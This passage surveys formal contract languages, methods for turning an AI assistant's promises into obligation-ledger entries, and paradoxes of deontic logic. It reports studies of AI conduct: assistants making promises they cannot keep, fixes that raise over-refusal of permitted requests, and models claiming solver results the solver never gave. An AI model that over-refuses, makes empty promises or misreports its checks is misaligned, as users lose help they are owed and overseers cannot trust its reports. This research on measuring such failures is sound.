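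A designer can also add variables for values such as balances and dates. Flood and Goodenough concede that real contracts need variables. For example, a party may change the address where the other must send notices. They warn that a machine with unrestricted memory can probably carry out any computation, and so loses the simplicity that made the original machine easy to check.

Rules and logics of events replace the list of states with a record of facts. In the SWI-Prolog version of the loan, one rule covers both repayments: there is a potential default if the borrower hasn't paid an amount by the end of the day it is due. A programmer adding a third repayment could reuse that rule, but would also have to change the rules that set the total due after a default and that end the contract after the second repayment. The program also avoids both lost-event errors described above, because it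 records each payment with its date and tests due dates whether or not the borrower owes tax.

The agreement requires the borrower to pay taxes on time for as long as it owes anything. The program checks this only when the borrower requests the loan and on the two repayment dates, a questionable choice that a comment describes as "one interpretation".

The event calculus, which Yolum and Singh used for commitments, also works from a record of events. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) uses a related logic, the situation calculus. Its method works backwards through a series of actions to turn a question about what an agent must do after them into an equivalent question about the initial situation. Neither method requires listing every state in advance.

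### Why financial contracts came first

Finance was an early success for contract languages. Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, created a small set of building blocks for financial contracts, along with a way to work out what any combination of them is worth. Bahr, Berthold and Elsman, in *Certified Symbolic Management of Financial Multi-party Contracts* (2015), extended the approach to agreements among more than two parties. In their language, an agreement by X to buy 100 US dollars from Y in 90 days, at 6.5 Danish kroner each, is:

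`90 ↑ 100 × (USD(Y → X) & 6.5 × DKK(X → Y))`

The arrow ↑ delays everything after it by 90 days, × multiplies the amounts and & joins the two payments. Bahr and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the software that analyzes and updates such contracts. One of the software's checks ensures that no payment depends on an exchange rate that will be known only after the payment is due.

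This works well because almost all the duties are transfers of money or other assets, with exact amounts and dates. The outside facts are mostly published numbers, such as exchange rates. When a fact is less clear, there is often an institution to settle it. Flood and Goodenough give the example of the standard derivatives agreement published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). A company's creditworthiness can decline in many ways, but a committee decides whether a "credit event", such as a failure to pay, has occurred. Dana and her assistant have no such committee to decide whether a room is quiet.

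Banks also have a strong incentive to formalize their contracts, because they need to value them and calculate their risks. Flood and Goodenough trace the ACTUS standard (Algorithmic Contract Types Unified Standards), a pilot project in 2015, to an earlier system that describes contracts by their common patterns of payments over time. Such a description can support valuation while leaving out much of the legal agreement. It needs to show what happens to the payments if a company defaults, but not how the parties should argue about whether it has defaulted.

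### Languages for other agreements

Outside finance, a language has to represent duties that aren't payments. A machine that only generates the permitted sequences of events may not show them. *Smart Contract Design Meets State Machine Synthesis* (2019) describes how to produce a state machine automatically from a logical description of a software license, but notes that the result doesn't make it easy to tell what each party must or may do after a given series of actions. *An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (2018) addresses this by attaching to each state the obligations, permissions and prohibitions that apply in it.

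Several languages for writing contracts make duties and powers explicit. A power is a right to change what someone owes, such as a right to terminate. *A Formal Language for Analyzing Contracts* (Szabo, 2002) proposed a language for lawyers to draft in, though no computer could run it yet. Symboleo, from researchers in Ottawa, expresses a contract as a list of obligations and powers. Stipula, introduced in *Pacta sunt servanda* (Crafa, Laneve and Sartor, 2021), is the closest of these languages to a finite state machine.

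| Language | Duty | Power or choice | Time | Breach and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahr and colleagues | A transfer from one party to another | A party's decision, such as using an option | A delay or a window, in days | Default is an outside fact that changes the transfers |
| Szabo | The mirror image of the other party's right | An event that occurs when a party chooses | Events before, during or after a period | A breach triggers a clause on damages |
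| Symboleo | Debtor, creditor, condition and result | A separate kind of clause | Before, after or within a period | A violation can give the other party a power |
| Stipula | A check at a deadline, with a penalty | An action open to one party in a given state | Events scheduled for later | Automatic transfers, or a decision by an authority |

Two other languages start from logic. CL, which Prisacariu and Schneider introduced in 2007, combines logics of obligation, action and time, according to Clack. A drafter can give a CL obligation a reparation, a further clause that applies if the debtor breaks the obligation. L4, a prototype language for laws and contracts, uses rules of the form "if ... then". *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) illustrates L4 with one rule that limits cars to 90 km/h on workdays and another that allows 130 km/h on highways. Both rules apply on a highway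 on a workday, so the drafter has to specify which takes priority.

Symboleo's four-part obligation closely matches the commitments in Singh's work, so it would suit a ledger for Dana's assistant. Stipula handles duties differently. Delzanno, Laneve and colleagues (2025), in *Decidability Problems for Micro-Stipula*, give the example of a rental in which the borrower pays in advance and must return a device after k hours, with half of the payment serving as a surcharge for lateness. Stipula expresses the deadline like this:

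```
now + k ≫ @Using {
    cost ⊸ Lender
} ⇒ @End
```

If the contract is still in the state "Using" after k hours, the program sends the whole payment to the lender and moves to "End". This replaces the duty to return the device with a charge for keeping it too long. That works for a contract that holds the money itself, but it doesn't bring the device back. It would also work badly for Dana, who wants a room, not a payment from her assistant.

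Prohibitions change in a similar way. In Stipula, a party can't take a forbidden action because the program doesn't offer that action in the current state. The program can't stop someone from damaging a rented bicycle, so Crafa and colleagues let the parties include an authority that monitors duties it can't enforce and settles disputes.

Even the label "breach" can mislead. Szabo analyzes a contract from Genoa in 1271 that was a loan, disguised because the Church forbade interest. Two men promised to pay 53 gold coins in Byzantine territory by September. If they didn't, they owed 583 shillings in Genoa, and if they failed to pay that, they owed double. Neither side expected anyone to travel, and the 583 shillings in "damages" were the intended repayment. A ledger that marked the first missed payment as a violation would match the wording but misrepresent what the parties had agreed.

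### Checking and using these languages today

Adding scheduled events to a state machine makes it much harder to analyze. Delzanno and colleagues studied a version of Stipula without money or other variables, and proved that no program can determine, for every contract written in it, whether a given clause could ever take effect. The proof uses the number of pending events as a counter, so the machine can count without limit even though it has finitely many named states. They also found that a program can always answer the question if the language is restricted so that every event happens immediately and no state allows both an event and an action by a party.

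Programs can still check many useful contracts. Hähnle, Laneve and Veschetti (2025), in *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts*, translate Stipula contracts into Java and verify them with an existing tool. This is fully automatic as long as no two loops in the contract share a state. In one of their examples, a farm deposits flour and a client buys it. To meet the requirement, they made deposits and purchases alternate, so the client can't buy twice in a row even if there is plenty of flour left. A real farm and client would probably want a different contract.

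Practical use remains limited. Bahr and colleagues reported in 2015 that many banks already used specialized languages for complex financial contracts, and LexiFi, a software company that grew out of Peyton Jones and colleagues' ideas, supplied such languages. Hähnle and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal reasoning about legal contracts in general was still rare in practice because the tools are complex.

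Energy trading is a promising middle case. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (Meloche, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a Symboleo contract in which a household sells electricity to a buyer. A buyer who pays late owes a fee, and the household may suspend delivery. If the power arrives late or at the wrong voltage, the buyer may terminate the contract. A user can add a phrase such as "within 2 weeks of Buyer paying Prosumer" to the English template, and the software updates the formal version and generates a program to monitor the contract. About 41 lines of Symboleo produced about 618 lines of code, not counting a shared library.

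These markets already use automated contracts, and their agreements vary in predictable ways. But a person still has to translate the original template into Symboleo by hand before the software can handle changes to it. An assistant that makes promises during a conversation has no such template.

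## Turning an agent's words into entries in the record

Without a template, a program has to build each entry from whatever the assistant wrote. Before it can write the entry, it has to identify the promise, work out who owes what to whom, find the condition and the deadline, and check whether the assistant can do what it promised. Each step can go wrong, and later steps usually can't correct the error.

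### Finding the promise

Tang and colleagues, who measured how often models make promises they can't keep, built a detector for the first step. It is a language model that reads the user's message and the assistant's whole turn, meaning everything the assistant does before the user can reply. It then lists each promise to do something after the turn ends. Its instructions sort sentences like this:

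| The assistant writes | Counts as a promise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll keep an eye on it." | Yes | It concerns later action, though with no deadline |
| "Once you send the file, I'll review it." | Yes, but separately | The assistant will run again when the user writes |
| "I can help you set reminders." | No | It describes an ability |
| "Let me check that," before a tool call | No | The assistant finishes the check within the turn |
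| "Done! Reminder set for 9am." | No | It reports an action, and a separate step checks the report |
| "I will follow up next week," in a letter drafted for the user | No | The promise is the user's |

Promises in text that an agent drafts for users are hard to filter out. When Tang and colleagues applied the detector to chat logs from 2023 and 2024, people confirmed only 7 of 49 statements it had flagged as empty promises. Most of the rest described what the assistant was about to do in the same reply, or came from stories, emails and role-play that users had requested, so a ledger built this way would attribute many fictional characters' promises to the agent.

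The detector did better in the main experiment. Human annotators found a promise in 94% of the replies it flagged, but it missed 31% of the replies in which they had found one. Those misses do little harm in a study of failure rates, since they can only make the rates look lower. They matter more for a ledger, because a missed promise never gets an entry.

"I'll try to find you a quiet room" is a harder case, and the detector's instructions don't mention it. The sentence commits the assistant only to looking for a room. If the entry's result is "Dana has a quiet room for Friday", the ledger will show a broken promise when every room is taken, though the assistant never promised to find one. If the program writes no entry, Dana has no recorded claim even if the assistant never looks. A better entry would make the search the result. Someone would still have to decide how much searching is enough,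 for example checking all the building's rooms that can seat the group.

### Who owes what, and by when

When a chatbot says "someone will call you", it can't make the call itself, and the colleague who can hasn't agreed to. The company that runs the chatbot is the most plausible debtor, so the entry should name it. How often this problem arises depends heavily on the agent's role. Promises on behalf of other people made up 1.3% of the small models' promises when the prompt described a generic assistant with no tools, and 27.3% when it described a support agent for a utility company.

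The creditor can be unclear too. Tang and colleagues assume it is the user, which is reasonable in a private chat. But if Dana's assistant writes "I'll find us a quiet room" to everyone invited to the meeting, each of them may be a creditor.

A program often needs context to record a deadline. It has to convert "tomorrow" into a date in somebody's time zone. "I'll get back to you" contains no deadline, so the program must either leave the field blank, in which case the entry can never be marked as violated, or guess a deadline that nobody agreed to.

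A program can even confuse a duty with a permission. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) describes a system that translates written policies into rules a computer can check. It treats "must" and "shall" as signs of obligation and "may" as a sign of permission. The system correctly classified 86.9% of the rules in a university's policies. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.810 to 0.370 on 200 clauses from leases. The score for permissions was 0.038, because leases often grant them with "shall be entitled". The human labels for the university's rules also needed twelve corrections, two because someone had marked "may not" as a permission.

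### Checking that the act is possible

Tang and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an agent's setup can make a promise empty:

- **Capability:** no tool performs the act, as when an assistant without email says "I'll email you the summary".
- **Temporal:** the act falls at a time when the assistant won't be running, and it can't schedule anything.
- **Agentive:** another person must act, and the assistant has no way to pass on the request.

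The status of the same words depends on which tools the assistant has and whether it uses them. "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" is empty if the assistant has no tools, or only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. If the assistant has a scheduler, the statement is "anchored" when it sets the reminder in the same turn and "unanchored" when it doesn't.

The three extra tools were a scheduler, a memory and a ticket system, and each removed only the failures it addressed. Without tools, 54.8% of the small models' promises were empty for temporal reasons and 43.9% for lack of a capability. The scheduler cut the temporal share to 0.2%, but 32.1% of promises still required something no tool could do, such as sending an email.

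The anchoring test checks only for a call to a suitable tool. It doesn't compare the details, so a reminder set for the wrong day passes. In Dana's case, the program would also have to compare the booking date and the room's size and noise level with what the assistant promised.

Most decisions about feasibility and anchoring follow fixed rules. A language model is then given a further prompt and answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether the agent declines the request or claims an action that no tool performed. Ordinary code maps the answers to one of eight outcomes.

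Two people labeled 300 replies to test this checker. On the 100 replies they both labeled, they agreed almost perfectly on the outcome, with a kappa of 0.94 (0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree). The checker chose the same outcome as they did for 77% of replies, a kappa of 0.70. It caught 92% of the failures they identified, but 31% of the failures it reported were false alarms. The sample deliberately included many replies with promises, so false alarms would probably be more common in ordinary use.

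A promise the agent can't keep still counts as a promise, and Dana may stop looking for a room because of it, so a ledger shouldn't discard the entry when the feasibility check fails. The ledger could mark the entry as needing repair, or the program could correct the reply before Dana reads it.

### The price of fewer empty promises

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes. The first adds a few facts to the prompt about when the assistant runs. The second adds a "capability card", which instructs the model to call the right tool immediately or say that it can't help. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any flagged replies.

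A model can avoid every empty promise by refusing every request, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, or how often models refused requests they could have fulfilled. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the small models. Before any fix, these models failed in 45.9% of replies without tools and 14.8% with a scheduler. With the scheduler, they also refused 6.9% of the requests they could have fulfilled.

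| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting looks like the best option, although it raised over-refusals by 5.0 points in the setup with a memory tool. Its results are probably somewhat too favorable, because the same checker triggers the rewrites and scores them. Rewriting also never adds a tool call. If the assistant has a scheduler and says "I'll remind you at nine" without using it, the rewrite removes the promise, and the user still has no reminder.

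The models that promised most cautiously weren't always the most useful. Without tools, Llama 3.1 8B failed in 50.2% of replies, compared with 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B. But with a scheduler, Llama made a suitable call in 77.1% of replies and refused only 0.5% of the requests it could have served, while Qwen refused 15.0%.

### Nine translations of the same law

Statutes and contracts are harder to translate than the two sentences in which Dana's assistant made its two promises, because their clauses contain exceptions and depend on one another. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine language models to formalize ten provisions of EU law. Each formalization was a tree of yes-or-no conditions, joined by operators such as AND and OR, with a legal consequence at the top. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine, also matched the conditions across trees. A SAT solver,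 which searches for combinations of true and false values that make a formula true, then found the cases in which two trees gave different answers.

The same method would work on Dana's promise. Suppose two models translate "Once the agenda is final, I'll book a quiet room" as follows:

- A: the room is owed if the agenda is final AND Dana has not released the assistant.
- B: the room is owed if the agenda is final AND Dana has not released the assistant AND a quiet room is free.

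The translations differ only when the agenda is final, Dana has not released the assistant, and no quiet room is free. A program could turn that case into a question for her, such as "If every quiet room is taken, do I still owe you one?"

Vernie and Grabmair found 304 pairs of translations with enough matching conditions for a useful comparison. Only about half of these pairs gave the same answer in every case. Having more matching conditions barely affected the number of disagreements.

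Some disagreements reflected uncertainty in the law. In one scenario, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' translations prohibited it under the EU's AI Act and four allowed it. The translations differed on whether an exception for law enforcement applies only to lawfully acquired data, and commentators on the Act also disagree about how to read that exception.

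Other disagreements came from mistakes. A term in a consumer contract can be unfair only if the parties didn't negotiate it individually. Kimi K2.5 counted a term as not negotiated only if the business wrote it in advance and also can't prove any negotiation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 correctly treated either condition as enough. But GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 both made a different mistake about the same rule, and comparing those two models' translations can't reveal it.

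The models received only the text of each provision. A lawyer would also read the related articles, official guidance and past cases, and translations that drew on those sources might differ less.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Contracts also rely on things the parties leave unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this with confidentiality agreements. Existing labels recorded whether a statement followed from a clause, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers relabeled 400 examples by a stricter standard, under which a statement follows from a clause only if the clause can't be true while the statement is false. This changed 71 labels from "follows" to "neither" and 18 from "contradicts" to "neither".

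For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Strictly, this rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, but a reader might conclude that they are ruled out either way.

The two people who applied the new labels agreed on 81.0% of examples, a kappa of 0.627. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed without another assumption. Language models tended to supply the assumption. When one model formalized a clause about returning materials on request, it added permissions and a duty that would outlast the agreement, neither of which was in the clause.

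Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of using the translations: either a solver evaluated them, or the model that had written a translation was told to run the solver and report the answer. All five models scored higher the second way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0%, compared with 74.5% for the solver. But the models often reported an answer that the solver didn't give when Wang and colleagues ran it. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Without the invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6%. So when an assistant says "I checked the ledger, and this is allowed", its statement is not good evidence that it ran any check.

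A translation can also be logically sound and still apply to the wrong people. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one language-model agent formalize parts of the EU's data protection law and four others review the results. In one case, a manufacturer hired an outside health service to examine its workers. An exception in the law let the health service process their medical data, but the formalization applied it to the whole examination program, so it also let the employer's personnel department use the data. Human reviewers caught the error after the reviewing agents missed it. A "calendar access allowed" entry could cause the same problem for Dana, because it doesn't specify that only her assistant has access.

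### When translation works

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration and housing law. Models could answer directly or write a program that applied the rules to the facts. On the hardest tax calculations, the best score was 44.4%. Adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes made a large difference. For example, OpenAI's o3 solved 90.8% of the hard baggage problems with them and 18.5% without.

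The errors varied by subject. Dou and colleagues examined hard problems that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed every time they wrote programs to solve them. In housing law, more than 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations without worked examples, about half came from applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status.

Newer models do much better on some legal translation tasks. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) turned US tax forms into programs with one function for each box. Their system ran each program on tax returns with known answers, found the boxes with wrong values, and had a model rewrite only the functions for those boxes. With GPT-6, the program was correct on all 51 tax returns in a separate test. When the models translated the forms in a single attempt, GPT-6 got 95% of returns right and GPT-5.5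 got 17.5%. With the repairs, GPT-5.5 also reached 95%.

Tax forms are unusually suitable because their instructions are fairly concrete and a known return gives the right value for every box. Dana's promise has no such answer key, but a program could make a small one by asking her about specific cases, such as when every quiet room is taken.

### One reading, used many times

A company may want to translate a contract once and then apply the result to thousands of transactions. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, describe such a system from their company, Delos AI, which handles about 1,000 billing events a month under more than 150 agreements. In a test with 400 events from four contracts, the system answered 99.5% correctly, compared with 82.8% for the best model that reread the contract for every event.

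The system is consistent because it fixes the interpretation in advance, but this also means that one misread clause affects every transaction it covers. If a translator reads "within 30 days of delivery" as "within 30 days of the order", the program will use the wrong date for every late fee it calculates under that clause. A model that rereads the contract each time might make just as many mistakes, but they would differ from case to case.

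Repeated errors can be easier to find because they form a pattern, and one correction fixes all future cases. But they can also do great damage before they are corrected. Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, cite an Australian case in which thousands of erroneous welfare debts led to a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. They argue that people should compare encoded rules with existing law early and regularly while writing the code.

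On a smaller scale, a ledger entry that has lost the word "quiet" misdirects the search, the booking and the final check alike.

### Whose reading counts

When two translations disagree, the right one could depend on what the speaker meant, what the hearer understood, or what a reasonable person in the hearer's place would have understood. Relying on the speaker's meaning again raises the question of whether a model has intentions, and perhaps nobody at the company that runs it ever considered the sentence.

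*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows why this matters. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline's employees later said this wasn't possible. According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot told customers to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and its message linked to a page that ruled out such claims. Moffatt hadn't opened the page.

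The tribunal sided with Moffatt, though that page would have been strong evidence for Air Canada if only the airline's intention had counted. According to Business Law Today's summary of the decision, a consumer can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. That reasoning is closer to a test of what a reasonable customer would have understood than of what the airline intended.

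Air Canada also suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as if it were a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). So the decision supports naming the company as the debtor when its chatbot says "someone will call you".

However, the tribunal didn't enforce the chatbot's words as a promise. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, explains that it awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada's contractual defense failed because it didn't provide the relevant terms. Low (2024), writing on a mailing list for legal scholars, wondered whether such terms would be enforceable against a consumer. Steve Hedley, also on the list, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather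 superficial analysis. The ruling is evidence of how a tribunal may treat a chatbot's statements, but it doesn't settle when they become binding promises.

The case also shows a gap in promise detection. The chatbot told Moffatt how to claim a refund, but Tang and colleagues' detector excludes suggestions to the user and descriptions of other systems, so it would probably have produced no entry for the sentence that cost the airline money. A company that wants to track what its agent has led customers to expect has to record some policy statements as well as promises.

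Relying only on the hearer's understanding would go too far the other way, because Dana might take "I'll look into it" as a guarantee of a room when most people wouldn't. A reasonable person's reading seems the best default, but applying it requires the conversation as well as the entry. An earlier message might show that Dana needs the quiet room for a recorded interview. The ledger should therefore keep the assistant's exact words and the surrounding messages with each entry.

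The assistant could also show Dana the entry and ask her to confirm it. That would catch many errors, but only if she reads it. Moffatt, for example, never opened the page that contradicted the chatbot. If the entry differs from the message Dana read and relied on, the message should usually prevail.

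## What follows from a recorded obligation, and the paradoxes of deontic logic

Even if the ledger records exactly what Dana's assistant promised, a program needs rules for deriving some obligations from others to work out what the assistant owes at any given moment. Logicians have proposed many such rules since 1951, when the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic a field of its own. A program that applied the best-known set, standard deontic logic, to a ledger would soon produce entries that nobody agreed to, even though the rules look harmless.

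### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds one symbol, O, to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Op means "it is obligatory that p". O¬p means that p is forbidden, and Pp, "it is permitted that p", is short for ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives three principles for O:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "p only with q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
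- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if the logic proves p, it also proves Op.

The arrow is weaker than the English "if". The formula p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false.

Logicians usually explain O with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory in the original world happens. Op is true when p holds in every acceptable world, and Pp is true when p holds in at least one. D follows from the assumption that every world has at least one acceptable world. The actual world may not be acceptable, so an assistant can owe Dana a room and fail to book it.

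K and necessitation give a rule called inheritance: if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. If the logic proves p → q, then by necessitation it proves O(p → q), and K turns that into Op → Oq. The rule seems reasonable, since a duty to book a quiet room should imply a duty to book a room, but it causes most of the paradoxes.

### Four puzzles for a tracker

Alf Ross published the oldest of the puzzles in 1941. "The letter is mailed" implies "the letter is mailed or burned", so a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Likewise, the assistant's duty to book a room implies a duty to book a room or delete Dana's calendar. If a tracker stored that conclusion as an entry and the assistant deleted the calendar, the entry would move to "discharged". The original entry would still be open, but the ledger would also record the deletion as a kept promise.

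Some logicians think Ross's paradox rests on a confusion. The assistant books the room in every acceptable world, so "books or deletes" is true in all of them, and none of this permits it to delete anything. The conclusion sounds wrong only because nobody would say "book or delete" when they knew that booking was required. This is a fair defense of the logic, but it doesn't help a program that treats each derived obligation as a separate promise. If the assistant deletes something and never books the room, the program would still record the promise to "book or delete" as kept.

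The free choice problem is that people draw an inference from permissions that standard deontic logic does not support. If Dana tells the assistant, "You may use the library or the small room," people infer that it may use the library. But P(l ∨ s) requires only one acceptable world in which the assistant uses either room, and the assistant could use only the small room in every acceptable world. A tracker that relied on this logic could not confirm that the assistant may use the library.

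Adding the missing rule, P(p ∨ q) → Pp, would make any one permission imply permission to do anything. Inheritance also works for permissions, so "may read the calendar" implies "may read or delete the calendar". With the new rule, that implies "may delete the calendar".

The Good Samaritan paradox, which Arthur Prior published in 1958, starts from a duty to help a man who has been robbed. If a program writes this as O(h ∧ r), for "Jones helps Smith and Smith has been robbed", inheritance gives O(r), so Smith ought to have been robbed. A tracker makes the same mistake if it records "tell Dana about the failed booking" as "the booking fails and the assistant tells Dana", and then concludes that the booking ought to fail. One common answer is that the duty is conditional, meaning that if Smith has been robbed, Jones ought to help him. The commitments in Singh's work have this form, since they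 keep the condition separate from the result.

James Forrester's paradox of gentle murder (1984) shows that separating the condition isn't always enough. Doe must not kill his mother, but if he does, he must kill her gently. Killing her gently implies killing her, so if Doe does kill her, it follows by inheritance that he ought to kill her.

Rules about data often take this form. Suppose the assistant must not share Dana's calendar, but if it does, it must share only the times when she is busy. Once it shares the calendar, a tracker using standard deontic logic would derive a duty to share the busy times, and from that a duty to share the calendar, which the first rule forbids.

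### Chisholm's paradox and Dana's room

The assistant's second promise to Dana was to warn her if it can't book a room. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when another obligation has been violated. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic can't represent such obligations properly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses an example much like Dana's, in which someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend ought to apologize.

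Let b mean that the assistant books a quiet room, and t that it sends Dana a failure notice. Assume that the agenda is final and ignore the deadlines for now. Four statements describe the situation:

1. Ob: the assistant ought to book a room.
2. O(b → ¬t): it ought to be that if the assistant books a room, it doesn't send a failure notice.
3. ¬b → Ot: if it doesn't book a room, it ought to send a failure notice.
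4. ¬b: it doesn't book a room.

The assistant never made the second statement, but Dana would assume it, since a false notice would send her looking for a room she already had. All four statements can clearly be true together, and none follows from the others. Yet statements 1 and 2 give O¬t by K, while statements 3 and 4 give Ot. D rules out both holding, so an ordinary broken promise produces a contradiction in this logic.

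The two conditionals have different forms, but writing them alike doesn't solve the problem. If statement 3 becomes O(¬b → t), it follows from Ob, because b logically implies ¬b → t, and recording the fallback promise adds nothing. Worse, Ob also implies O(¬b → ¬t), so the ledger would also contain a duty to keep quiet about a failure.

If statement 2 is instead written as b → O¬t, it follows from ¬b alone, whatever anyone promised, because a conditional with a false first part is true. By the same reasoning, b → Ot follows too. Either way, the program avoids the contradiction by making one of the conditionals trivial.

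Giving up D doesn't help much either. The assistant would still have a duty to send the notice and a duty not to send it. These combine into a duty to do both, which is a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything, inheritance then makes everything obligatory.

Removing statement 2 from the record also leaves a problem. The other three statements imply O(b ∧ t), a duty to book a room and to tell Dana that there isn't one. Logicians call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. It is consistent, but the assistant could comply only by sending a false notice.

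### Promising the same room twice

Suppose the assistant has also promised a colleague, Omar, a quiet room at ten on Friday, and only one is left. People often make conflicting promises like this by accident. In standard deontic logic, if each promise creates an obligation and the two can't both be kept, the ledger is inconsistent and every other entry in it becomes useless.

Logicians have tried three main ways to stop a conflict between duties from making everything obligatory. They can stop separate duties from combining into one, restrict inheritance, or adopt a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where all three are too weak. Someone has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones. They also have to visit Tom and, if they visit him, deliver a letter. The conflict doesn't involve Tom, but none of the three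 approaches lets a program conclude that the letter must be delivered. Newer "adaptive" logics suspend the usual rules only for the duties in conflict, which is closer to what a ledger needs.

Another approach ranks the duties. A parent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should still rush a choking child to hospital, because the duty to the child overrides the promise. Standard deontic logic would then describe only the duties that aren't overridden. The assistant can use a ranking to decide which promise to keep, but the other person still has a complaint. If Dana gets the room, Omar's entry should still become "violated" unless he releases the assistant.

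### Repairs and their prices

Chisholm's paradox relies on two kinds of inference. Factual detachment derives a duty from a conditional duty and a fact. For example, there is no booking, so the assistant ought to send the notice. Deontic detachment uses another duty in place of the fact. For example, the assistant ought to book a room, so it ought not to send a notice. Unrestricted use of both leads to the contradiction, and most repairs limit one of them. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014) argues that no repair has won general acceptance because the paradox contains several problems that need separate solutions.

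**Dyadic deontic logic** treats conditional obligation as basic. O(q|p) means q is obligatory given p, and is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Suppose the best worlds for Dana have a booking and no notice, the next best have a notice but no booking, and the rest are worse. Then the assistant ought to book, ought not to send a notice given a booking, and ought to send one given no booking. These three obligations are consistent, and none follows from the others.

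However, the logic no longer allows factual detachment. Even when the booking has failed, the best worlds are still those with a booking and no notice. A program therefore can't conclude that the assistant ought to send the notice, which is the one conclusion Dana needs from it. Many supporters of the logic add a restricted rule that allows this conclusion once the failure is settled, meaning that nobody can change it.

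**Time-indexed duties** build on that idea. On Monday, the assistant ought to book a room and ought not to send a notice. Once its failure to book is settled, it ought to send one. The duty not to send a notice and the duty to send one don't conflict because they hold at different times.

Somebody then has to decide when the failure is settled. If every quiet room is taken at eleven on Thursday, a cancellation that afternoon could still free one, so strictly the failure isn't settled until Friday, long after the notice was due. Dana's ledger avoids the wait by starting the duty when a search fails, even though a later search might succeed.

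Time also doesn't help when an obligation applies at the same time as the violation that triggers it. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from Prakken and Sergot in which there ought to be no dogs, but if there are dogs, there ought to be a warning sign. The sign is required while the dogs are there.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones separate ideal duties from actual ones. In their system, what the parties have decided to do helps determine which duties are actual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape. If an assistant simply decided not to look for a room for Dana, its only actual duty would be to send her a notice, even while it could still find her a room.

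**Defeasible deontic logic** uses rules that hold unless something overrides them. In Daniel Bonevac's version, the conclusion drawn from the facts takes priority, so the program derives the duty to send the notice but not the duty to withhold it. However, a violated duty can look like an overridden one. If the assistant skipped the booking to deal with an emergency, it may have done nothing wrong, but if it forgot, it did something wrong.

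Guido Governatori's reparation chains keep that difference. The chain b ⊗ t means that the assistant must make the booking and, if it doesn't, must send the notice as reparation. The violation activates the next link and stays on record. Some contract languages include similar clauses.

A drafter has to decide the order of each chain and whether doing the second act makes up for not doing the first. A merchant who fails to ship and refunds 110% of the price has arguably put things right. A notice gives Dana time to look elsewhere, but she still has no room. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, neither conclusion follows in a cautious defeasible logic.

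**Input/output logic**, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats each norm as a pair consisting of a condition and what it requires, rather than as a statement that is true or false. It takes the facts as input and returns the obligations. Dana's norms would be (always, b), (b, ¬t) and (¬b, t).

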